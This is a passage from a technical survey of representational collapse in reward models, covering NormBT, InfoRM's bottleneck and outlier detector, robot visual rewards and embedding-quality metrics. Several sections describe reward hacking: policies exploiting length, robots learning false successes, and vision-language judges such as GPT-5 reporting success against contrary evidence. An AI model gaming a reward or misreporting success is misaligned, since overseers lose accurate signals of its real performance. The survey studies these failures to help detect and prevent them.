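The argument is weaker for the encoder, which is also trained. Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound on its gradient, and they assume that if two inputs have similar representations, changing the encoder's weights changes both representations similarly. This assumption can fail. For example, if an encoder with one weight θ computes φ(x) = x² − θx, then at θ = 3 the inputs 1 and 2 both have the representation −2. Increasing θ by 0.1 changes the representations to −2.1 and −2.2, so training can still separate them.

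In practice, the distance between a pair's representations predicted the length of the full gradient well. After dividing out the prediction error, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between gradient length and distance for Gemma 2B. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 somewhat later. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with representations farther apart had larger gradients.

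This matters most when a small difference in the text decides which answer is right. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, contains pairs of answers in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. In one of them, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by a single character. The correct one checks whether each divisor is prime, while the other checks the original number. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request differ in almost every word, so their representations are much farther apart.

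### Weighting pairs by distance

Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, divides the loss on each pair by the distance between its representations:

L = −E[ω ln σ(r_w − r_l)],  ω = μ / (‖φ_w − φ_l‖ + ε).

ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, which keeps the typical weight near 1. Training treats ω as a constant. If μ is 5 in the example above, the distant pair has a weight of 0.5 and the close pair has a weight of 50, so both head gradients have a length of 2.5. The close pair's reward gap still grows a hundred times more slowly than the distant pair's, because NormBT removes only one of the two factors of distance in Δd.

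The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for two language models, each trained on two sets of 80,000 comparisons.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, standard (%) | Reasoning, NormBT (%) | All four categories, standard (%) | All four categories, NormBT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
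| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The averages come from the four category scores. For Llama on Unified-Feedback, Xie and colleagues report a standard average of 75.2, which does not match their category scores.

In a repeat of the comparison with five random seeds and half the data, NormBT still gained 5.2 points on reasoning, with a reported error of 2.1. When the two Gemma models disagreed, NormBT's additional correct answers were mostly on pairs with close representations, as the theory predicts. Gains on harder benchmarks were smaller. For one pair of models, overall accuracy rose from 57.9 to 59.0 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences, and from 30.1 to 34.2 per cent on RewardBench 2.

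Part of NormBT's benefit may come from limiting the influence of distant pairs. Standard gradient clipping raised Gemma's reasoning accuracy from 75.4 to 78.0 per cent, about half of NormBT's gain. Removing the running average from NormBT reduced reasoning accuracy to 65.0 per cent, because the typical distance drifts during training and changes the size of the updates.

NormBT can also reduce accuracy on pairs that differ more. Llama trained on Skywork lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. A greater risk is that NormBT gives a large weight to pairs whose responses are close because nothing important distinguishes them, even if the annotator chose at random. Xie and colleagues used human-annotated or curated data and removed pairs with identical ratings. They warn that noisy data or near-duplicates would need more care.

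### The information bottleneck in InfoRM

Some researchers deliberately compress the representation. A policy can obtain high scores by exploiting features that the reward model mistakes for quality, such as length, which is a form of reward hacking. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trace the problem mainly to reward models that rely on such spurious features. Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which keeps what predicts human preference and removes other details. With X for the responses, S for their compressed representation and Y for the annotator's choice, the aim is to maximise

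I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y).

The first term is the information S carries about the choice. The second is the information S carries about the responses beyond what the choice reveals, and β sets how heavily to penalise it.

These quantities are hard to compute directly, so InfoRM optimises a bound on them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, an extended version, describe the procedure. For each response, the encoder produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for every coordinate. Training adds random noise of that size, so the head receives z = m + sε with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian. The loss for one comparison is

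L = −ln σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + β (K_w + K_l),

where K is the KL divergence between a response's noisy representation and a standard Gaussian. Each coordinate contributes

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 for every response incurs no penalty and carries no information, because the head receives only noise. Suppose another coordinate records whether a response is formal, with m = 2 for formal responses, m = −2 for informal ones and s = 0.5. Its penalty is 2.32β per response, or 0.46 per comparison of two responses at β = 0.1. Keeping the coordinate in this form therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the preference loss by more than 0.46 on average. Otherwise training moves the means together or increases the noise until the head can no longer distinguish formal from informal responses, which is the kind of near-collision InfoRM is designed to produce.

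Under this objective, information is relevant if it helps predict the training labels. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, length predicts their choices, and the bottleneck may keep it. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. The bottleneck can therefore reduce length bias, but the objective does not guarantee this.

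### Outliers as a sign of reward hacking

Miao and colleagues also use the compressed space to detect reward hacking. They take responses from the language model before reinforcement learning and compute the mean m₀ and covariance Σ of their compressed representations. The Mahalanobis distance of a new response with representation z is

D = √((z − m₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m₀)).

D measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. If the original responses have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 along two independent coordinates, a shift of 2 along the first gives D = 1, but the same shift along the second gives D = 20.

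If the original representations follow a K-dimensional Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues flag a response when the probability of a D² at least that large is below 0.01. They measure the severity of hacking by the share of responses flagged, which should be about 1 per cent if the policy has not changed.

GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses used to check the signal, based on signs such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses were far from the original ones in InfoRM's space, while normal responses stayed close. The share of flagged responses was low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply when hacking began. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. Ordinary distance and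 cosine similarity did not clearly separate hacked responses from normal ones, even in InfoRM's space.

The 1 per cent threshold may not be an accurate false-alarm rate, because Miao and colleagues filtered the original responses to make their distribution closer to a Gaussian. A large distance shows only that a response is unusual, and a policy that learned a better style of answer could also move away from the original responses. But a hacked response will have a normal-looking distance if the bottleneck merges it with normal ones.

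They also subtract a multiple of D from the reward during reinforcement learning, which discourages the policy from producing outliers. This is an alternative to the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy's probability for each token close to that of the original model.

### Results with and without compression

With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with InfoRM clearly beat those trained with a standard reward model. For Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 58.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 13.9 per cent, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost for Llama 2 and Mistral, but lost more often for Llama 3 (25.1 per cent wins, 27.3 per cent losses) and Qwen2.5 (29.7 per cent wins, 37.8 per cent losses). InfoRM still showed some reward hacking on these prompts. Adding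 the outlier penalty gave it more wins than losses for all four models.

InfoRM was also more accurate on comparisons unlike its training data, gaining between 1.2 and 3.8 points on RewardBench, depending on the language model. On held-out comparisons from the training datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the win rates and hacking labels, which both depend on GPT-4's judgement.

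In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla trained reward models with information bottlenecks on safety-related preferences and examined which features survived. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck, at several values of β. These autoencoders break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, but safety-relevant features also became weaker. Standard reward models scored higher on average on RewardBench than the best bottleneck model.

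The objective may explain this. A coordinate that affects the score adds noise to every comparison, unless the head learns to ignore it when it is irrelevant. Keeping that noise small adds a penalty to the loss for every response, even when the coordinate carries no information about it. With m = 0 and s = 0.5, the penalty is 0.32β per response, or 0.064 per comparison at β = 0.1. If the distinction that the coordinate records decides only one comparison in a hundred, recording it improves the average loss by at most about 0.007 compared with a tie. Training would then remove the distinction, even though it might be essential in that one comparison.

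The disagreement over RewardBench may come from the training data. Miao and colleagues trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so their labels covered a wider range of distinctions. Liu and Shukla trained on safety data, and they describe their compressed models as specialised safety auditors that are worse at judging preferences in general. Training on safety labels does little to make a bottleneck keep the information needed to judge a computer program. The difference in training data does not explain why safety features weakened too. The sparse autoencoder results also need some caution, because the second autoencoder may represent a surviving feature differently, making it seem to have disappeared.

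### Keeping the language-model features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, take the opposite approach and try to preserve the encoder's original features. Their starting point is earlier evidence that a new, randomly initialised head can distort a pretrained encoder. The Bradley-Terry gradient shows how this could happen. For a linear head, the gradient with respect to the preferred response's representation is

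∂L/∂φ_w = −(1 − σ(d)) u.

Training therefore pushes φ_w along u and φ_l in the opposite direction. At the start u is random, so the first updates move the representations along a direction unrelated to quality.

Yang and colleagues keep the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, alongside the new score head. Both use the same representations, and the total loss is

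L = (1 − α) L_BT + α L_text.

They tried three versions of the text loss. Two are forms of DPO. The simplest raises the probability of the preferred response:

L_text = −E ln σ(β ln π(y_w|x)),

where π is the model's probability for the response and β is a positive constant. Changes that would make the representations useless for predicting text now raise the loss.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma 2B. The training data and the first test come from Unified-Feedback, while HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench contain other kinds of prompts and responses.

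| Method | Comparisons | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard training | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average of an ensemble | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Simplest text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Frozen encoder | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard training | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
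| Average of an ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Simplest text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The text loss helped most on unfamiliar data and when comparisons were scarce. With a linear head on Mistral 7B and 40,000 comparisons, it raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 78.3 per cent. With 400,000 comparisons the gain was smaller, from 76.3 to 79.5. The frozen encoder did worst in every column of the table, so the encoder has to adapt to the new task, but without losing too much of what it could already represent.

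These results do not show directly that more features survived, because Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not the information in the representations. The text loss applies only at positions with a next token to predict, but the score comes from the last position, so the loss protects the scored vector only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share. That vector could still be compressed as in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, where compression was much stronger at the last token than on average. Measuring the same angles in a model trained with the text loss would show whether the loss protects the scored vector.

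## What a policy does when the reward cannot tell outcomes apart

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. If a reward model gives a good outcome and a bad one the same high score, training can make both more common. If it gives nearly the same score to everything a policy is likely to produce, training has little basis for favoring one output over another.

### Merged outcomes rise together

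With the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy π close to a reference policy π₀, training on one prompt tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an output drawn from π and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. This follows from rewriting the objective as β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. DPO's implicit reward comes from solving the same equation for r. For any two outcomes a and b,

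π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If a and b have the same representation, they have the same reward, so the exponential is 1. The odds of a relative to b are then the same as in the reference policy, no matter how high the reward or how weak the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to put a cube in a container. It succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, and in 4 per cent it ends up holding the cube just above the container, which the reward model represents in the same way as success. The other 95 per cent are obvious failures with a reward of zero. If r/β is 5 for the first two outcomes, their probabilities are multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, before normalisation. The three weights are then 1.48, 5.94 and 0.95, which normalise to 18 per cent success, 71 per cent holding the cube above the container and 11 per cent obvious failure. The table shows the result for other values of r/β.

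| r/β | True success (%) | False success (%) | Other (%) | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 72 | 28 |
| 5 | 18 | 71 | 11 | 89 |
| 8 | 20 | 79 | 1 | 99 |

The reward is still useful, since true success rises from 1 to 18 per cent. But four out of five apparent successes are false at every setting, so true success cannot exceed 20 per cent. Whether the new policy is better depends on how much harm a false success does. If each one does as much harm as a true success does good, the net value of 100 attempts falls from −3 to −53. InfoRM's outlier signal would not reveal the change if its encoder also merged the two outcomes.

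Best-of-N selection has the same limit. With 50 attempts and ties broken at random, the selected attempt appears successful 92 per cent of the time but is actually successful 18 per cent of the time.

In a near-collision, unlike an exact one, weakening the penalty can magnify the effect of a small difference in reward. Suppose true success scores 0.1β higher than false success. At r/β = 5, this raises the rate of true success only from 18 to 19 per cent. Dividing β by 50 makes the gap five times the new β, and 97 per cent of apparent successes are then true. This works only if true success has the higher score and the gap is larger than the noise in the scores. Such a weak penalty also gives the policy more freedom to exploit other errors in the reward.

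The formula describes the best policy, but training may stop long before reaching it. Developers commonly run only a few passes over the prompts, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out. Along the way, the odds of merged outcomes can change. Take a policy with a separate adjustable number θ for each outcome, which it converts into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Without the penalty, gradient ascent changes θ at the rate

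dθ(y)/dt = π(y) (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. False success starts out four times as common as true success, so its θ grows four times as fast. By the time measured success reaches 89 per cent, about 87 per cent of attempts are false successes and only 2 per cent are true ones. A neural network shares its weights between outcomes, so its odds could shift in either direction.

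### Flat scores weaken the learning signal

The same equation shows what happens when the scores barely differ. If every output the policy is likely to produce has a reward close to r̄, all the changes are close to zero. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which they define for a given policy and prompt:

Var(r) = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are two independent outputs of the policy. A pair with the same representation contributes nothing to it, and a constant encoder makes it zero.

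RLOO, a widely used training method, compares the reward of each response with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If the robot policy above makes eight attempts, there is a 66 per cent chance that none even appears to succeed. All eight then get the same reward, so the comparison gives no direction for improvement.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long training takes. If V is the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

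V^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the training reward. The proof shows that the objective's higher derivatives are small as well as its initial gradient. Otherwise, the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

Low reward variance can result from the scale of the reward alone. Dividing all rewards by ten divides the variance by 100, and a developer can undo this by multiplying them by ten. But multiplication cannot separate two outputs with identical scores, and it magnifies noise along with real differences.

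Accuracy does not measure this separation, because it depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, because it can give nearly the same reward to all the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They also prove that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make learning fast, because it can give a high reward to a single good output that the policy already produces occasionally. The proof covers policies with a separate θ for each output, as in the robot example.

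Their experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows some of these rewards, converted to a common scale.

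| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the dataset's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

Training on the flattened reward raised the policy's true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and could reverse.

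After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. The negative correlation is based on only a few reward models and is partly due to the deliberate inclusion of an accurate but flat reward. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

High variance is not enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest rise in its own score but not in true reward. The robot example has the same problem, since the reward separates apparent success from failure well but does not separate real successes from false ones. The best reward model also differed between policies, since a distinction that matters for one policy's outputs may never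 arise in another's.

These experiments show what flat scores do, not where they come from. Razin and colleagues flattened the scores directly, without merging any representations.

### Distance to a goal image

A robot's reward can be computed by comparing a camera image with an image of the goal. The simplest measure, pixel distance, often works poorly. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained to reach a position shown in an image. In one successful run around a simulated wall, the pixel distance stayed at the same noisy level until the agent was close to the goal. A reward based on that distance would have been about equally low along almost the whole route. Even at the goal, the distance did not reach zero because the two images never matched exactly.

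They instead trained an encoder φ so that the distance between two embeddings reflects the smallest number of steps needed to get from one image to the other. The value of an action a is

Q = γ^‖f(φ(o), a) − φ(o_g)‖,

where o is the current image, o_g is the goal image, f predicts the embedding after the action and γ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away gives a value of 0.35. If training only required f to predict the next embedding, a constant encoder would satisfy it perfectly, as in a JEPA. Every distance would then be zero and every state would look like success. Florensa and colleagues avoid this by also training Q to reflect how many steps apart the images are.

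A single image does not show how fast an arm is moving, so states that differed only in velocity still looked alike. The simulated robot arm often oscillated around its goal. Florensa and colleagues suspect that the missing velocity was one reason, and suggest giving the network several frames. If they are right, a better encoder for single images would not help, because the velocity is already missing from its input.

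A reward based on distance to the goal can also fail to distinguish outcomes that the encoder represents differently. If the goal's embedding is at (0, 0), outcomes at (3, 4) and (5, 0) are both 5 away and get the same reward, even if one is a near success and the other ends with the object knocked off the table.

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a more recent version that uses the image encoder already inside a robot's policy. The system stores embeddings of the final images from successful demonstrations. It scores a new attempt by

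s = exp(−d/τ),

where d is the average squared distance to the nearest stored embeddings and τ sets how quickly the score falls. With τ = 0.1, a success at d = 0.01 scores 0.90 and a near miss at d = 0.02 scores 0.82. Reducing τ to 0.01 widens the gap, to 0.37 against 0.14. If the near miss has the same embedding as a success, no value of τ separates them.

The paper's test task is placing a cube in a container, and the planned checks include near misses, such as a cube still held above the container. The paper also proposes adding camera views when one view cannot distinguish success from a near miss. It describes a method and a test plan but reports no results for the reward itself.

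### Four sources of error in a visual reward

Suppose a visual reward model gives full marks to a robot that is still holding the cube above the container. The error could arise at any of four points:

- **Camera view.** The gripper hides the cube, so success and failure produce the same image.
- **Representation.** The images differ, but the encoder gives them the same or nearly the same vector, as CLIP does with CLIP-blind pairs.
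- **Reasoning.** The vectors differ, but the later layers draw the wrong conclusion from them.
- **Calibration.** The model ranks the two outcomes correctly but scores both too high or too close together.

All four can produce the same wrong reward and therefore the same bad policy. Only an error in the representation counts as representational collapse, and most studies of robot rewards do not measure the representations.

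### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could rate a robot's progress from video. The models rated 2,831 episodes on a scale from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The average error was 0.81 points for GPT-5 (2025) and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025), which Google built for robotics. RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues fine-tuned for this task, had the lowest error, at 0.67.

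They then used three rewards to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. The table shows how often the policy succeeded in 20 trials per task.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgement | 75 | 90 |

Training on the more accurate of the two reward models also produced the better policy. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance. They measure accuracy by how far each score is from the correct one, so a model that rates every episode 3 has a large error. The seemingly conflicting results on language models are based on ranking accuracy, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

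Lee and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained only the later layers, and the error of the 8-billion-parameter model still fell from 0.89 to 0.67. The frozen image features must therefore have contained at least some of the information that the original model failed to use. Collapse in the image encoder cannot explain that part of the error, though it could explain some of the remaining error.

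Most robot datasets contain only successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failure examples by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Without these examples, the error of a 4-billion-parameter version rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Training on successes alone does little to teach a model to separate them from near misses, in either its representations or its scores.

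### SOLE-R1

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the robot starts with random movements and learns only from a model's rewards. SOLE-R1 is a vision-language model that describes what has changed in a video at each step and then estimates progress. With its rewards, the robot learned to succeed at least 50 per cent of the time on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks using GPT-5's rewards and 5 using Gemini 3 Pro's.

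RoboReward had almost no success in this test outside one group of simulated tasks. It scores only complete episodes, and a robot moving at random rarely makes progress, so most of the robot's episodes may have received the same low score. This would fit the finding that a reward can work well for training one policy but barely vary across another policy's episodes, although the tasks and robots also differed from those in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

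Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's reported progress with the robot's actual success. Failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly combined high reported progress with low success, which the researchers class as reward hacking. SOLE-R1's failures more often combined low reported progress with low success. It usually detected that the robot had failed, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to guide learning. These patterns resemble the two consequences of merging, which are more frequent false successes and scores that vary too little.

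The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. The table shows the share of errors for three of the models.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Object's state unclear from the view | 29 | 11 | 13 |
| Relied on appearances typical of success | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Reported success despite contrary evidence | 9 | 42 | 38 |
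| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 |

Many of SOLE-R1's errors involved events that the camera showed poorly or that happened between two of the model's estimates. GPT-5 and Gemini most often erred by reporting success when the images contradicted it, for example by treating a gripper near an object as a grasp. The cause could be faulty reasoning, or the encoder could have lost the difference between touching and grasping. Reviewing the videos and answers is not enough to determine which.

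SOLE-R1 failed in different ways depending on what was removed from its training. Removing the written descriptions made its progress estimates flatter and noisier. Reward hacking increased when the training data lacked realistic failed attempts, even though the data still included successful videos with sections played in reverse. Schroeder and colleagues measured only the rewards and the robot's success, so we can't tell whether these changes affected the representations, the reasoning or the calibration.

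### Hidden states and overoptimisation in language models

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising but the quality of its outputs does not. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the policy moving away from the kinds of response that the reward model was trained on. The paper's method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the vectors the policy computes while processing a response.

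Two responses with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Responses with more similar hidden states also received more similar rewards. Late in training, the reward model often gave nearly identical scores to all the responses to a prompt.

GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so it can magnify tiny differences in score. Two responses with scores of 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same update as two with scores of 0 and 1. If the difference is only noise, the policy learns to prefer one of them at random, a risk that Huang and colleagues also describe.

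R2M combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's representation before the score head. During reinforcement learning, it updates the head and the part that combines the vectors, but not the underlying language model. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on a new comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. A second loss term favours groups in which a few responses stand out. That term standardises the scores first, so it affects their pattern but not their overall spread.

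When Llama 3 8B was trained with RLOO, R2M raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot answers, from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. Updating only the score head gave a win rate of 31.0 per cent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4 per cent, so their content mattered. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

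The policy's hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information that the original reward model did not use. That information may have been missing from the reward model's scored vector, or present in a form that its head could not use. R2M also uses the policy's vectors at every position in the response, while the original head uses only the vector at the last position. The new comparisons use the reward model's own scores as labels, so if a good response and a bad one tie for the highest score, the choice between them is still arbitrary.

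The link between similar hidden states and similar rewards does not show that representational collapse caused the overoptimisation. Two equally good answers with nearly the same content should have similar hidden states and similar scores. As a policy settles on one style, its responses become more alike, which would bring their hidden states and scores closer together even if the encoder could still distinguish responses as well as before. The policy's own features can also degrade, as they did in Moalla and colleagues' PPO agents. To show that collapse was the cause, researchers would need to find responses that people clearly rank differently but the reward model represents almost identically, and show that separating those representations reduces the overoptimisation.

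## Measures computed from the embeddings alone

Developers can check an encoder for collapse without labels by running a few thousand inputs through it and computing a single number from the embeddings. This takes little enough compute to repeat during training. The number describes the embeddings as a whole, for example how many directions they fill or how tightly they cluster. An encoder can score well on such a measure, including effective rank, and still fail to separate two particular inputs.

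### Variance and average similarity

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of each coordinate,

sⱼ = √Var(zⱼ).

If the standard deviation sⱼ of every coordinate is close to zero, the encoder has collapsed completely. Because sⱼ depends on the scale of the embeddings, it is easier to interpret after rescaling them to length 1. If the rescaled embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, each of their d coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.022 for 2,048 coordinates. The measure does not detect dimensional collapse, because every coordinate can vary even when all the embeddings lie on a single line.

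Small batches make the variance estimate noisy. For a Gaussian coordinate, its typical relative error is √(2/(N − 1)) for a batch of size N, which is 9 per cent when N is 256 and 82 per cent when N is 4. Almpanakis and Kreshuk say this is why variance-based regularisers become unreliable in very small batches.

Mean cosine similarity measures whether the embeddings point the same way. With uᵢ for embedding i rescaled to length 1, the average over all pairs of different inputs is

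c = (‖Σᵢ uᵢ‖² − N) / (N(N − 1)).

An average pairwise cosine similarity near 1 can mean collapse, but it can also come from a shift that all the embeddings share, as in anisotropic text embeddings. A low value does not rule out collapse. If half the embeddings are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the average is about zero, although the encoder produces only two vectors.

### Measures of the spectrum

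RankMe is the effective rank computed from singular values instead of variances. If σₖ are the singular values of the matrix that has one embedding per row, the shares are

pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

Garrido and colleagues proposed using the rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions along which they vary, to choose training settings without labels. They argue that the outputs of a linear classifier cannot vary along more directions than the embeddings do. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the classifier should output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These targets vary equally along nine directions, so if the embeddings vary along only three, a least-squares classifier can account for at most a third of the variance in the targets. Increasing the rank beyond the number of classes does not raise this limit further.

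A high rank is necessary for good accuracy under this argument, but it is not sufficient. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a random network can have a high effective rank, and that a linear map can change the spectrum arbitrarily. For example, stretching the weak directions until all the variances are equal maximizes the effective rank without adding any information about the inputs.

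Stable rank divides the total variance by the largest variance in any direction:

stable rank = Σᵢ λᵢ / maxᵢ λᵢ.

For centred embeddings, the stable rank equals NESum. It depends heavily on the strongest direction. For example, if one direction has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 2, the effective rank computed from the variances is 20, and RankMe is 89.

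α-ReQ, from 2022, describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. It assumes that λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) and estimates α from the slope of a straight line through a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i. If the 10th eigenvalue is 0.1 and the 100th is 0.01, α is 1. If the 100th is 0.001, α is 2. Its proposers argued that values near 1 are best, based partly on a theoretical result about linear regression.

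Garrido and colleagues found that this power law fits embeddings that have not collapsed but fits collapsed ones poorly. α-ReQ is therefore hardest to interpret when embeddings have collapsed, which is when a developer most needs it.

### One spectrum under different conventions

The choice of formula can change the result considerably. The table shows several measures for the earlier example with variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, taking the total variance as 1.

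| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 1.18 |
| RankMe (singular values), centred | 2.23 |
| RankMe, not centred, with a mean of length 3 along the strongest direction | 1.48 |
| Entropy of the singular values, without the exponential | 0.80 |
| RankMe, centred, divided by the number of coordinates | 0.56 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 |

Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so in RankMe a direction with 1 per cent of the variance gets almost 8 per cent of the sum of the singular values.

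RankMe, as Garrido and colleagues define it, does not subtract the mean embedding. A large mean along the strongest direction lowers the value, as in the table, but a mean in a new direction can raise it. For example, if embeddings vary only along two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, RankMe is 2. Adding a shared mean of length 1 in a third direction raises it to 3.

*Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) gives the formula without the exponential. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reports RankMe with and without dividing it by the number of coordinates. Dividing can reverse a conclusion, as that paper's results below show.

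### LiDAR

A direction can have high variance without recording anything useful. LiDAR tries to exclude such directions, and it needs several altered views of each input to do so. It treats each input as a class. Σ_b is the covariance of the inputs' average embeddings, and Σ_w is the average covariance of the views around their own input's average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

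Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

Suppose an embedding has ten independent coordinates. Two of them separate images well, with a variance of 1 between images and 0.1 between views of the same image. The other eight are mostly noise, with a variance of 0.01 between images and 1 between views. All ten have nearly the same total variance, so RankMe is about 10. LiDAR's eigenvalues are 10 for each of the two useful coordinates and 0.01 for each of the others, so LiDAR is about 2.06.

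LiDAR treats whatever the alterations change as noise, even if the encoder's eventual users need it.

Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR on I-JEPA, the image JEPA. They trained models with different settings and compared each measure's ranking of the models with their ranking by linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet. When they varied one setting at a time, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.82 for LiDAR and 0.58 for RankMe, so LiDAR put about 91 per cent of pairs of models in the right order and RankMe about 79 per cent. The model that LiDAR ranked highest had an accuracy of 67.9 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for RankMe's top-ranked model and 70.6 per cent for the most accurate model.

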